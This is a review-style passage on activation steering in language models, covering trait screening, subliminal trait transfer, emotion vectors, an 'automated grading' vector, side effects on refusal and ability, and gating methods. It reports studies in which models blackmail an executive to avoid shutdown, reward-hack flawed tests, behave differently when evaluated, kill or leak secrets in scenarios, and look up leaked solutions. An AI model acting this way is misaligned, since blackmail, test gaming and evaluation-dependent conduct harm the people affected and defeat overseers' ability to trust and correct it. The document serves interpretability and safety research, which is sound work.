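
Because a full sweep takes hours for each trait, the researchers tried to predict the label without steering:

1. Have the model answer 20 to 40 questions with no vector, and score the answers.
2. Label the trait natural if the average is at least 70.
3. Label it intractable if the model refuses to write examples of the trait.
4. Label everything else steerable, and run the full sweep on it.

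The screen agreed with the full sweep on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B (92.5%) and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b (88.5%). Always guessing the most common label would have been right for 53% and 56% of traits, respectively. The more serious mistake is to call a steerable trait natural, because the trait then skips the sweep. This happened once, with optimism in gpt-oss-20b. The other nine mistakes sent natural traits to a sweep they didn't need. The screen avoided the sweep for 40% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 56% in gpt-oss-20b.

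Some of this agreement follows from the method, because the screen and the full rules apply the same cut-off to the same kind of baseline score. The nine unnecessary sweeps must have come from differences between two measurements of the baseline, or from labels that departed from the written rules. The sweep rarely changed the conclusion that the unsteered answers suggested. A tester who only wants to know a model's defaults may therefore need only its ordinary answers. Steering adds information mostly about traits with low baselines.

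### Traits that training put there

Researchers can test whether steering affects trained-in traits by deliberately training a known trait into a model. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) during evaluation but not in real use. Adding a steering vector during an evaluation made the model behave as if it were in real use.

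Models can also pick up traits from training by accident. In subliminal learning, a student model trains on text from a teacher model and picks up the teacher's preference, even though the text never mentions it and may contain only number sequences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces much of this effect to a single direction. It measured how closely the change in the student's activations matched the vector behind the teacher's trait. The match grew steadily over the first 1,000 training steps, but stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. If training adds something like a steering vector, a tester should be able to recover it by subtraction and try it on the original model.

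#### A preference passed down ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, carried out that test in September 2026. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they call the base, and worked as follows:

1. Train a copy of the base on 90 answers that all mention owls. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue 30,000 number sequences, and keep only the continuations made of digits and punctuation.
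3. Train a fresh copy of the base on those numbers. This is generation 1.
4. Have generation 1 produce numbers in the same way, train another fresh copy on them, and continue to generation 10.

They ran three such chains. To measure the trait, they asked each model 20 new questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. A human rater checked 340 answers and agreed with the count every time.

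Under the model's default system prompt, which was also used during training, all the teachers' answers mentioned owls. The rate fell to 56% in generation 1 and 21% in generation 10 (38 of 180 answers), compared with none of 300 for the base. When Vo and colleagues used an empty system prompt instead, generation 10 mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. The teachers still did so in 75% to 87% of theirs, so the test could still detect the trait. Testing with only the empty prompt would therefore have missed the trait in generation 10.

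To build the vector, Vo and colleagues kept the text the same and varied the model, which is the reverse of CAA:

v = mean over q of [h_student(q) − h_base(q)]

Here q runs over 20 other prompts about choosing an animal, and h is the activation at the last token of the prompt. They scaled v to length 1 and added it to the base at layer 26 of 28, at every token of the answer, with α = 300. That push is 0.93 times as long as a typical activation at that layer. The table shows how often the steered base mentioned an owl:

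| Vector taken from | Default system prompt | Empty system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 10, first chain | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Generation 10, second chain | 23.3% | 6.7% |
| Generation 10, third chain | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| All three chains (95% interval) | 21.1% (12.8–30.0%) | 18.9% (12.2–26.1%) |
| Model trained on numbers from an untouched base | 0% | 0% |
| Generation 10 of a chain that failed to pass on the trait | 0% | 0% |

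The students' vectors made the base model mention owls under the empty prompt, although the students themselves never did. Vo and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that training tied the behaviour to the default prompt. The students still had the trait in the sense that the change from training could produce it.

The controls support this. All the vectors had the same length, so their size can't explain the difference. Training on numbers in general can't explain it either. A random vector reached at most 3.7% at any layer. Steering was also more specific than reading the activations. The students' activations had moved in the teachers' direction on every prompt, even under the empty system prompt, but they had also moved along a decoy direction with no owl content. Adding that decoy direction to the base produced almost no mentions of owls. In the chain that failed to pass on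 the trait, the students' activations had also moved in the teachers' direction, but much less. At layer 24 under the default prompt, they had moved only 15% to 18% as far as their own teacher's, compared with 56% to 58% for generation 10 of the successful chains. Under the empty prompt, the failed chain's generation 10 had barely moved.

However, the push was much larger than the change it came from. At layer 24, generation 10 had moved between 26 and 31 units along the teachers' direction under the empty prompt, while a push of the same relative strength at that layer would be about 198 units. The experiment therefore shows that a strongly amplified version of the trained-in change is enough to produce the trait, but not that the change would produce it at its natural size.

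The useful range of doses was also narrow. With α at 150 or 225, the pooled rate was between 3% and 6%, and at 450 the text became incoherent. At layers 1 to 20, even the teachers' own vector induced the trait in at most 2% of answers. A tester who tried only the middle layers, or only a moderate dose, might have concluded that the training had no lasting effect.

In principle, the method needs only a trained model and its base, so a tester could use it without knowing which trait to look for. This study did use some knowledge of the trait, since the prompts used to build the vector all asked about animals and the scorer counted only owls. The study also tested only one harmless trait in one model, and the researchers chose two of the three chains because most of the number sequences from those chains' teachers had passed the filter.

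### Emotion vectors and blackmail

Mentions of owls are harmless and easy to count. Researchers at Anthropic applied steering to more serious behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, they built vectors for emotions such as desperation, anger and calm from 1,000 generated stories per emotion.

In one test, the model works as an email assistant and learns from the company's mail that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, it tried to blackmail him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. A baseline of 22% suits a steering test because the rate can rise or fall. The runs used an early, unreleased version of the model, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone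 in this test.

The researchers also measured activity along the vectors while the model worked without steering. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose sharply as the model weighed its options and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when it went back to routine email. This evidence that the state accompanies the behaviour, combined with the finding that steering towards the state makes the behaviour more common, is stronger than either result alone. But The Decoder reports only the direction of these effects, not the steered rates or any comparison with random vectors, so their size and specificity are unclear from its account.

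Steering with the "angry" vector increased blackmail at moderate strength. At high strength, the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage. A score that counted only blackmail would fall at that point, although the model's conduct had not improved.

The second test used programming tasks with requirements that the model could not meet honestly, though it could pass the tasks' tests by exploiting a flaw in them. This is a form of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task). Adding the "desperate" vector made reward hacking more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common. In some runs with the "desperate" vector, the model cheated while its reasoning still looked calm and methodical. Subtracting the "calm" vector produced outbursts in capital letters. A judge that scored the text for desperation would have detected the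 outbursts but missed the cheating that looked calm.

Anthropic suggests monitoring these vectors for early signs of trouble, but they reflect a passing state more than a lasting trait. When the model writes a story, the vectors follow the emotions of its characters, so a high reading for desperation may be unrelated to the model's own situation. Anthropic also found that the training that turned the model into an assistant raised the activity of emotions such as "gloomy" and "reflective" and lowered that of "enthusiastic". The evidence for this trained-in change comes from reading the vectors, not from a steering test.

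Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the first part of the study in Llama 3.1 8B with 171 emotions and found that the vectors also form there and correlate with the model's preferences. This supports the method but isn't evidence about blackmail. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) added controls in three models that take both images and text. Adding a vector built from images of one emotion raised the probability of that emotion's name and, on average, lowered the probability of five others. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect. The paper compared these effects with those of random directions of the same length and directions at right angles to the emotion vector. This is good evidence that such vectors can be specific to one emotion, though the test measured a choice among emotion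 words, not a decision with consequences.

### A vector for automated grading

*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, also from September 2026, describes a vector based on a situation instead of a trait, for the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers wrote 270 contrastive pairs. Both versions of a pair contained the same task, but one said that a script would check the answer and the other that a person would evaluate it. The researchers recorded the layer 36 activations at the last prompt token, took the mean difference between the two versions, and added it at every token. Positive coefficients steer towards the automated grader and negative ones towards the human.

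Neither version mentions violence or honesty, but steering changed how violently and honestly the model behaved. In simulated workplace scenarios where the model can cause a person's death or leak company secrets, harmful choices became more common with positive steering and less common with negative steering. In text-based adventure games, positive steering increased killing and the pursuit of power. It also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, partly because the model more often gave answers that it had identified as false in its reasoning. In some cases it reasoned that the popular misconception was probably the expected answer on a trivia test.

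The researchers had accidentally left the solutions to a set of coding tasks in the project's history. The model looked them up in 6 of 100 attempts with negative steering, 11 with no steering and 15 with positive steering. The 9-point difference between negative and positive steering has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so the true difference could easily be smaller.

The vector changed many behaviours at once, but not all of them for the worse. Positive steering reduced deception and manipulation in the games and slightly reduced blackmail. Negative steering increased sycophancy on three benchmarks and cheating on a set of impossible coding tasks. Steering had no clear effect on refusals of harmful requests.

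The researchers interpret the pattern with a theory from an August 2026 post, *RL creates split personas*. According to the theory, a model given enough reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for good results, learns to adopt whichever character is most likely to earn the reward in a given context. It might act as a ruthless test-taker where a program checks the answers, and as a well-behaved assistant elsewhere. The post describes the theory as "far from being proven". If it is right, the vector measures a set of traits that training put into the model and tied to one kind of situation.

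The researchers considered a simpler explanation, that the vector only gives the model information about what will score well. This would explain short, well-formatted answers and more cheating on tests. They argue it wouldn't explain why the model becomes less agreeable or more willing to kill someone in a scenario, since it isn't obvious that any automated grader would reward either change.

#### The commenters' readings

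Readers of the post proposed other explanations. One noted that the prompt pairs confound who grades with what they reward, because the script checks whether an answer is correct while the person rates how good it is. This commenter wrote prompts for all four combinations and rebuilt the vector, which had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original. The component contrasting correctness with quality had a similarity of 0.76 to the original, and the component contrasting machine with human graders had 0.66. A contrast between a ruthless and an ethical assistant had a similarity of only 0.02, so the original vector did not directly represent bad character.

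The commenter then removed from each part what it shared with the other, steered with each separately, and used a random vector of the same length as a control. In the table, the first number in each pair is for steering towards the human grader at a strength of 0.1, and the second is for steering towards the automated grader at the same strength. For the random vector, the two directions are arbitrary.

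| Vector | Killing | Leaking secrets | Reward hacking score | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% / 88% | 72% / 88% | 13 / 23 | 87.0% / 82.3% |
| Machine against human only | 72% / 72% | 72% / 72% | 12 / 23 | 87.0% / 83.8% |
| Correctness against quality only | 56% / 78% | 50% / 92% | 18 / 15 | 84.8% / 84.2% |
| Random | 66% / 72% | 78% / 62% | 18 / 17 | 84.1% / 85.1% |

The correctness part of the prompts produced the harm in the workplace scenarios, while the machine part produced the reward hacking and untruthful answers. This makes a single "automated grading" character a less likely explanation for both groups of effects.

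The control also weakens the leaking result, which is one of the main ones. The original vector moved the leaking rate by 16 points, and the random vector moved it by just as much in the other direction. The evidence for an effect on killing is stronger, since the original vector moved that rate by 34 points and the random vector moved it by 6. At a strength of 0.3, the random vector gave leaking rates of 94% and 48%, so the workplace scenarios are weak evidence at that strength. The random vector hardly affected reward hacking or TruthfulQA at either strength. These comparisons are rough because the commenter used only one random vector.

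The personality scores were mixed too. With the original vector at 0.3, the commenter found that the score for seeking power rose from 19 to 33, but the score for Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) stayed at its baseline of 34, whereas the post had reported a rise.

Another commenter suggested that Qwen's training had linked the word "human" with honest and cooperative behaviour, so that steering away from it produces the opposite. In reply, the researchers built a vector by contrasting the same tasks with a human-grader statement and with no statement about grading. Steering towards the human side reduced harm in the workplace scenarios, but steering away from it did not increase harm. They concluded that the harm comes mostly from the automated grader rather than the absence of a human one. The same vector gave less clear results in the adventure games.

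A third reading is that automated grading implies low stakes, so the model treats every scenario as a game. The researchers similarly suggest that the model may start to act as if it were playing a game it should exploit. The two readings lead to different predictions for prompts that describe an automated grader but also state that the outcome affects real people. The commenter who proposed the low-stakes reading asked for a test of such prompts.

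Others asked for vectors from unrelated contrasts, such as anxious against relaxed or "top shelf" against "bottom shelf". If those changed the model's behaviour as much as the grading vector did, the grading vector would be little evidence about the effects of training. The researchers agreed that they should run these comparisons. They also reported early results in which a vector contrasting two kinds of automated grader, an AI model and a script, changed some of the same behaviours. If that holds, a general difference between humans and machines can't be the whole explanation.

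The experiments support the post's titular claim about steering for some behaviours at low strengths. They don't show whether reinforcement learning created the link. Testing that would require repeating the experiments on a version of the model from before that training, much as Vo and colleagues compared their students with the base. The researchers have so far tested one model of moderate size. In preliminary runs, they used ordinary prompts to make tasks look more or less like automatically graded ones, and found effects in the same direction as those from steering.

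## Effects on other abilities and behaviours

A vector added to the residual stream affects everything the later layers compute, not only the target trait. A flattery vector that passes its gate may also make the model repeat itself, fail at arithmetic or comply with more harmful requests. Raj's limit on lost ability would catch some of these effects, but only those that show up on the three tests it covers.

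### Fluency and repetition

The most common explanation for broken text is that steering pushes activations out of the small region they seem to occupy during ordinary text. The later layers learned to process activations from that region, so a large push can give them an input unlike anything in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) turns this into a formula by assuming that activations become steadily less usable as the coefficient grows in either direction. This assumption matches the coherence curves that Bas and Novak measured, but it doesn't show where the region ends in a given model.

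*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) suggests that steering can cause repetition by lowering the probability of the words the model would otherwise have written next. The shift in activations can also build up as steering continues from token to token.

*Steering at the Source* instead attributes the problem to adding the vector to the residual stream, which carries the output of every earlier block, including information about facts, places and times unrelated to the trait. The researchers hypothesise that adding a vector there amplifies some of this unrelated information. In their experiments, text broke down sooner when they induced an extreme persona, such as a malicious one, than when they subtracted the vector to make a persona neutral. This result would also be expected under the small-region explanation, because neutral answers are closer to what the models normally write.

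Text can become incoherent over a narrow range of steering strengths. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* steered Qwen3.5-27B at its first 16 layers and collected answers to 313 harmful requests. All the answers were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 20% were at 3 and 1% at 5. Steering 16 layers at once has a large combined effect, so these strengths are a poor guide to steering at one layer.

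Testing single answers can also miss damage that builds up over a conversation. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that made it dismissive, then steered it towards compassion while an unsteered copy played a distressed user. When they added the vector uniformly, coherence declined over ten turns, and the model reused its own earlier sentences more than under two more selective methods. Unsteered models also repeat themselves more as a conversation grows, so the researchers compared every method with unsteered conversations of the same length.

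### Knowledge and reasoning

Early results suggested that steering does little harm to a model's abilities. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Panickssery and colleagues found that steering with coefficients of 1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, by only a couple of percentage points.

Steering can lower scores on some tests far more than on others. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) built a CAA vector for truthfulness and added it to Llama 3.1 8B. The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 43.0% to 61.0%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.6% to 59.8%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.7% to 15.8%.

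Dalili and colleagues attribute such losses to adding the vector to activations unlike those of the contrasting examples. Those examples were questions that invite misconceptions, and a mathematics problem produces quite different activations. The gap between the two tests probably also reflects the length of the answers. A multiple-choice question requires only a letter, while a mathematics problem requires several written steps, with the vector added at every token, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong.

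This helps to explain why general benchmarks can miss the damage. In *Steering at the Source*, MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the models' open-ended text had fallen apart. Two other common measures did little better:

- Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so a low value usually means fluent text. In Qwen2.5-7B, it worsened about equally in both steering directions, although coherence fell much faster in one of them. Repetitive text can also be easy to predict, which would keep its perplexity low.
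- IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Its scores fell modestly, and only at larger strengths than the ones at which coherence collapsed.

A judge's coherence score catches this kind of failure but doesn't measure accuracy or refusal, so a tester also needs to test written reasoning and safety.

### Refusal, and adding the vector during training

*Genesis Steering* (2026) reports that vectors that make models refuse harmless requests can also make them comply with harmful ones. Using such a vector to reduce needless refusals may therefore make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

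Vectors built for other traits can change refusal too, even when nobody adds them during use. In preventative steering, the researcher adds the vector of an unwanted trait while fine-tuning the model:

1. Build a vector for the trait, such as sycophancy, from the original model.
2. Fine-tune the model on the new data, adding the vector at one layer throughout.
3. Remove the vector before anyone uses the model.

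Suppose fine-tuning on a dataset would normally shift the model 3 units towards sycophancy. If adding the vector during fine-tuning already supplies 2 units, the weights need to learn only 1, and only that unit remains after the vector is removed. This method requires a fine-tuning run, and the researcher must know which trait to guard against. Researchers previously favoured it over steering during use because it preserved MMLU scores.

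In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether preventative steering also preserves refusal. They fine-tuned three models on data showing sycophancy or hallucination and raised the steering coefficient from 0 to 3. The table shows the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded, and how much of the trait remained at a coefficient of 3.

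| Trait and model | Attack success, no vector | Attack success, coefficient 3 | Trait score, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4 |

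Coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, and MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series. Neither measure revealed a side effect of the hallucination vector, which reduced successful attacks by 39 to 85 points, far more than it reduced hallucination. Most of the drop in successful attacks came at coefficients up to 1.25, where the trait score was still above 96.

Safety improved mainly because fine-tuning on the hallucination data had damaged it so much. Without a vector, that fine-tuning left attack success at 61% to 91%, compared with 8% to 48% for the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that the training data weakened refusal, that the vector counteracted this, and that persona vectors may partly overlap with refusal. They didn't run the safety tests on the original models, so we can't tell whether steering restored normal refusal or made the models stricter than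 they were before fine-tuning.

The sycophancy results were smaller and inconsistent. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, attack success on HarmBench ended at its starting value, compliance with unsafe prompts on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, and the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%. In every model, at least one safety test score rose while another fell.

The rise in Llama's attack success rate from 8.2% to 11.9% is the main sign that the method can make a model less safe on HarmBench, but it is weak evidence. The percentages match whole numbers out of 159 prompts, which would mean that successful attacks rose from 13 to 19. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 7 percentage points, and each result comes from a single training run.

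Tang and colleagues also tried ordinary steering, subtracting the vector from the original models during use. The trait score fell below 6 in every case, and coherence stayed above 89 in all but one. The exception was Llama with the hallucination vector subtracted at a coefficient of 3, where coherence fell to 40%. *Steering at the Source* describes the same pattern, in which text degrades when more of the vector is subtracted than is needed to suppress the trait. These results aren't directly comparable with those for preventative steering, because ordinary steering started from models that showed little of the trait, while preventative steering had to resist data that taught it.

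### Traits nobody meant to change

Siu, Crispino and colleagues systematically measured these side effects in *STEERINGSAFETY* (September 2025). They applied five steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each run had one target: making the model answer harmful requests, reducing its hallucinations or reducing its bias. They then tested the model on 17 datasets covering these three behaviours as well as social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgment.

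They summarised the side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

E = √[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ′ − yᵢ)²]

Here yᵢ and yᵢ′ are the scores on dataset i before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the target area. If four scores change by +6, −8, 0 and 0 points, E is 5, although the average change is only −0.5. Squaring stops gains from cancelling losses, but it also means E doesn't show whether the model became better or worse.

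Whatever the target, steering affected social behaviours and moral and political judgment the most, with entanglement above 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other two models. The social behaviours were sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong the conversation. Steering a model to answer harmful requests consistently made it more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations.

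Some side effects were hard to predict. Steering against answers that contradict the supplied text moved Gemma 2 2B towards left-leaning political statements and Llama towards right-leaning ones. Steering Llama or Qwen to comply with harmful requests made them quietly alter opinions they had been asked to rephrase less often. CAA and PCA vectors both made Llama invent fewer facts, but the PCA vector also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while the CAA vector increased them.

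Reasoning seemed little affected, with entanglement below 2% in every case, but the reasoning tests were multiple-choice and may not have detected the kind of loss that Dalili and colleagues saw in written mathematics. Siu and colleagues also discarded vectors that changed next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without that check, entanglement often more than doubled.

Herbster and colleagues point out that the benchmark did not measure whether the steered text was coherent. A judge model scored social behaviour from free text, so some of the changes in that behaviour may come from degraded answers.

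*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between the vectors explained at most 23% of the side effects, so most of them must arise in other ways, such as how the later layers respond to steering. A tester therefore can't rule out a side effect by checking that two vectors are nearly at right angles. The paper also presents a method that ranks a vector's likely side effects and predicts their direction before anyone applies the vector.

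### Two vectors at once

Some systems need two traits together, such as optimism and humour. Besides mapping 53 traits one at a time, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of its 19 general traits. The researchers added both vectors at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5 each. They compared each trait's score in the pair (P) with its highest score when steered alone (S):

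- A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 together and neither falls more than 20 points below S.
- It is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 while the other falls by more than 20.
- It is destructive if both fall by more than 20.

Of the 171 pairs, 64 were constructive, 67 were dominant and 40 were destructive. The result depended on whether the traits were natural (already shown without steering) or steerable:

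| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 | 120 |
| All | 64 | 67 | 40 | 171 |

All the destructive pairs combined two steerable traits. In pairs that combined a steerable trait with a natural one, the worst outcome was that the natural trait dominated, so the researchers describe a natural trait as an anchor.

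Some pairs may have failed simply because the combined push was too strong, and lower coefficients might have worked. Two vectors of equal length at right angles add up to one 1.41 times as long as either alone, and a coefficient of 2.5 was already the highest that the study used for single traits. As with the single traits, the study used no random vectors or coherence floor, so it is hard to tell a clash between traits from broken text. It also compared each pair with the best single-trait result, which makes a drop more likely.

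The rules also overlap, so a pair can count as both dominant and destructive, as when one trait falls from 90 to 60 and the other from 80 to 40. The exact counts therefore matter less than the finding that two vectors often fail together even when each passes a gate alone. In a more extreme case, the sum of Hewitt's two trained vectors steered for a third task.

### Steering three attention heads

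If unrelated material in the residual stream is what damages the text, steering a smaller part of the model should do less harm. In March 2026, *Steering at the Source* tested this by locating the attention heads that carry a persona:

1. Build a persona vector at each layer and find where its direction changes abruptly. This happened at the attention block of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B.
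2. Score each head in that block by the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of its own contribution to the vector and the whole block's contribution.
3. Keep the heads with the highest scores. The same three heads came top for all six personas in each model.
4. During use, add to each of these heads' outputs its own part of the persona vector, and leave everything else alone.

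As a check, the researchers used a system prompt to elicit the persona and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero. The trait score fell sharply, but zeroing random heads had no such effect.

For a fair comparison, each method's score is the average of the best trait scores it could reach at coherence levels from 80 upwards. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7, while the usual method of adding the vector to the residual stream at the end of the layer scored 17.8. Steering the heads was the best of five options in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

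The three exceptions in Llama were inducing evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For hallucination, adding the vector to the residual stream just after the attention block scored 56.3 and steering the heads scored 38.5. Steering the residual stream to induce these harmful traits also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did. The researchers conclude that harmful answers depend on more of the model than style does.

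The method needs no training, but it requires finding the heads in each model. That may be harder in larger models, since Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 had such heads in several layers instead of one. Steering only some heads also changes the steering direction, so the improvement doesn't prove that unrelated content in the residual stream caused the damage.

### Steering only some tokens

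Herbster and colleagues left the residual stream as the target but steered only the tokens that seemed to need it. They trained a classifier on activations from honest and dishonest answers, which gave them a direction u of length 1 and a boundary m along it. If a token's projection p onto u is below m, their mirror method reflects the token across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − p)u

If m = 1 and α = 1, a token at −2 moves to 4, a token at 0.5 moves to 1.5, and a token at 3 does not move. Ordinary steering would move all three by the same amount. A second method, called steering to a target projection, moves every token below the boundary to the same point on the honest side.

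An April 2026 study tested uniform steering and two selective methods on Llama 3.3 70B, with system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. At comparable coherence, all three methods recovered similar amounts of honesty (about 62 to 77 out of 100) and compassion (71 to 78). Uniform steering lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of general helpfulness, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The mirror method preserved these abilities best and repeated itself least in long conversations.

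The target method preserved ability with compassion steering but not with honesty steering on Llama. Activations for neutral prompts, such as ordinary instructions and exam questions, fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method steered them as if they were dishonest. The mirror method reduced ability less because it barely moves tokens just below the boundary.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, took a similar approach in November 2026 but fixed the share of tokens to steer in advance, so that methods differ only in which tokens they choose. They took the steering direction from a sparse autoencoder. One of their gates steers the tokens whose projections are lowest. The other gate sets a probability of steering each token:

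pₜ = p₀ + κ₁eₜ + κ₂ēₜ

Here eₜ is how far the current token falls short of a target projection, ēₜ is a running average of recent shortfalls, and p₀, κ₁ and κ₂ are constants. The gate keeps pₜ between 0 and 1. The running average makes it steer more during a long drift away from the trait than after a single stray token.

For fear and sadness, steering about half the tokens this way produced 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them. The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language while it answered ordinary instructions. The table shows how often GPT-5 mini judged the steered answer better than the unsteered one.

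| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Share of distinct word pairs | Preferred to unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.91 | |
| All | 41.2 | 0.68 | 43.2% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 0.81 | 50.1% |
| Half, lowest projections | 24.5 | 0.89 | 57.1% |
| Half, with running average | 23.9 | 0.90 | 56.2% |

Skipping steering on a random half of the tokens removed much of the damage, and choosing which tokens to skip removed nearly all of it. Choosing them takes about a millionth of the computing time of a pass through the model. The researchers also applied three corrections to every steering method, including one that restores the activation's original length and one that penalises repetition, so uncorrected steering would probably do worse. Gemma 2 2B was a base model, with no training as an assistant, so the preference rates above 50% don't show that steering improves a finished chatbot.

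### Skipping unrelated prompts

A run-time gate can also make the decision once per prompt. Dalili and colleagues developed one in July 2026 that works with existing steering methods. It takes the activation at the last token of the prompt and measures the distance d to its 32nd-nearest neighbour among the undesired examples, in this case false answers. It then multiplies the steering by

g = 1 / [1 + (d/d₀)²⁰⁰]

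The reference distance d₀ is set so that 98% of the undesired examples fall within it when the same measurement is made among those examples. The large exponent makes the gate almost a switch, so a prompt 2% closer than d₀ gets 98% of the steering and a prompt 2% farther away gets 2%.

The steering methods were built from TruthfulQA and tested on Llama 3.1 8B with and without the gate. SphericalSteer and COBRAS are newer methods that rotate the activation instead of adding a fixed vector.

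| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| CAA | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| CAA with gate | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5% | 1.0% | 45.5% |
| SphericalSteer with gate | 61.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| COBRAS with gate | 63.6% | 47.7% | 61.6% |

The gate restored nearly all the lost ability but lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points across the four methods tested. It adds little computation because it runs once per prompt. COBRAS itself adds 32% to the time per token. Using fewer examples and steps cuts this to 7% but lowers the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points.

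The setting of d₀ has a large effect. Raising the 98% setting to 99.5% improved COBRAS's TruthfulQA score by 3.7 points but cut its GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. In Mistral 7B, the 98% setting was too strict and blocked most of the useful steering. Loosening a gentler gate, calibrated on the TruthfulQA prompts without their answers, reduced ability more gradually.

The gate may also work less well in practice than in these tests. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts included five worked examples, while the TruthfulQA prompts had none, so a gate could partly separate them by format. On two sets of trivia questions in the same format as TruthfulQA, the gentler gate let through 31% and 50% of the steering on average, compared with 7% on GSM8K and none on MMLU. It might therefore let through more steering on a mathematics question asked without examples.

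Gates also don't reduce side effects on the prompts they steer. Siu and colleagues tried a similar method, which steers only when a prompt resembles the target examples. For harmful requests, it kept the full effect of steering and brought entanglement close to the level of their filtered vectors. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold. When they used it to make Llama contradict the supplied text less often, the model still became more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

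## Why a vector that passes can fail on other prompts and models

A gate averages over its test prompts, and the average can rise even though the trait falls on some of them. In this invented example, a tester tries a flattery vector on 40 prompts of two kinds:

| Prompts | Number | Score without steering | Score with the vector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal messages | 28 | 20 | 70 | +50 |
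| Questions about code | 12 | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| All | 40 | 20 | 50.5 | +30.5 |

If the rule requires a gain of 30 points, the vector passes, but it would make a programming assistant less flattering than before. Another vector that raised every score by 30.5 points would get the same result under the rule and be much more dependable.

To tell the two vectors apart, the tester has to look at the change on each prompt. Free-text answers vary from run to run, so a drop on one prompt may be chance unless the tester collects several answers to it. Multiple-choice scores don't vary this way because the model computes the same answer probabilities each time. Most of the evidence about reversed effects comes from multiple-choice questions.

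### Prompts that a vector pushes the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this variation prompt by prompt. They built CAA vectors in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about an assistant's personality and attitudes. They tested each question at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and recorded the logit of the answer that matched the trait minus the logit of the opposed answer. They fitted a straight line to each question's results and called its slope the steerability. A slope of 2 means the difference rises by 2 when the strength rises by 1, and a negative slope means the vector shifts the model toward the opposed answer.

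The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of them were negative. For corrigibility, most questions had slopes near a single positive value. For myopic reward, the slopes formed two separate clusters, so the average described few of the questions.

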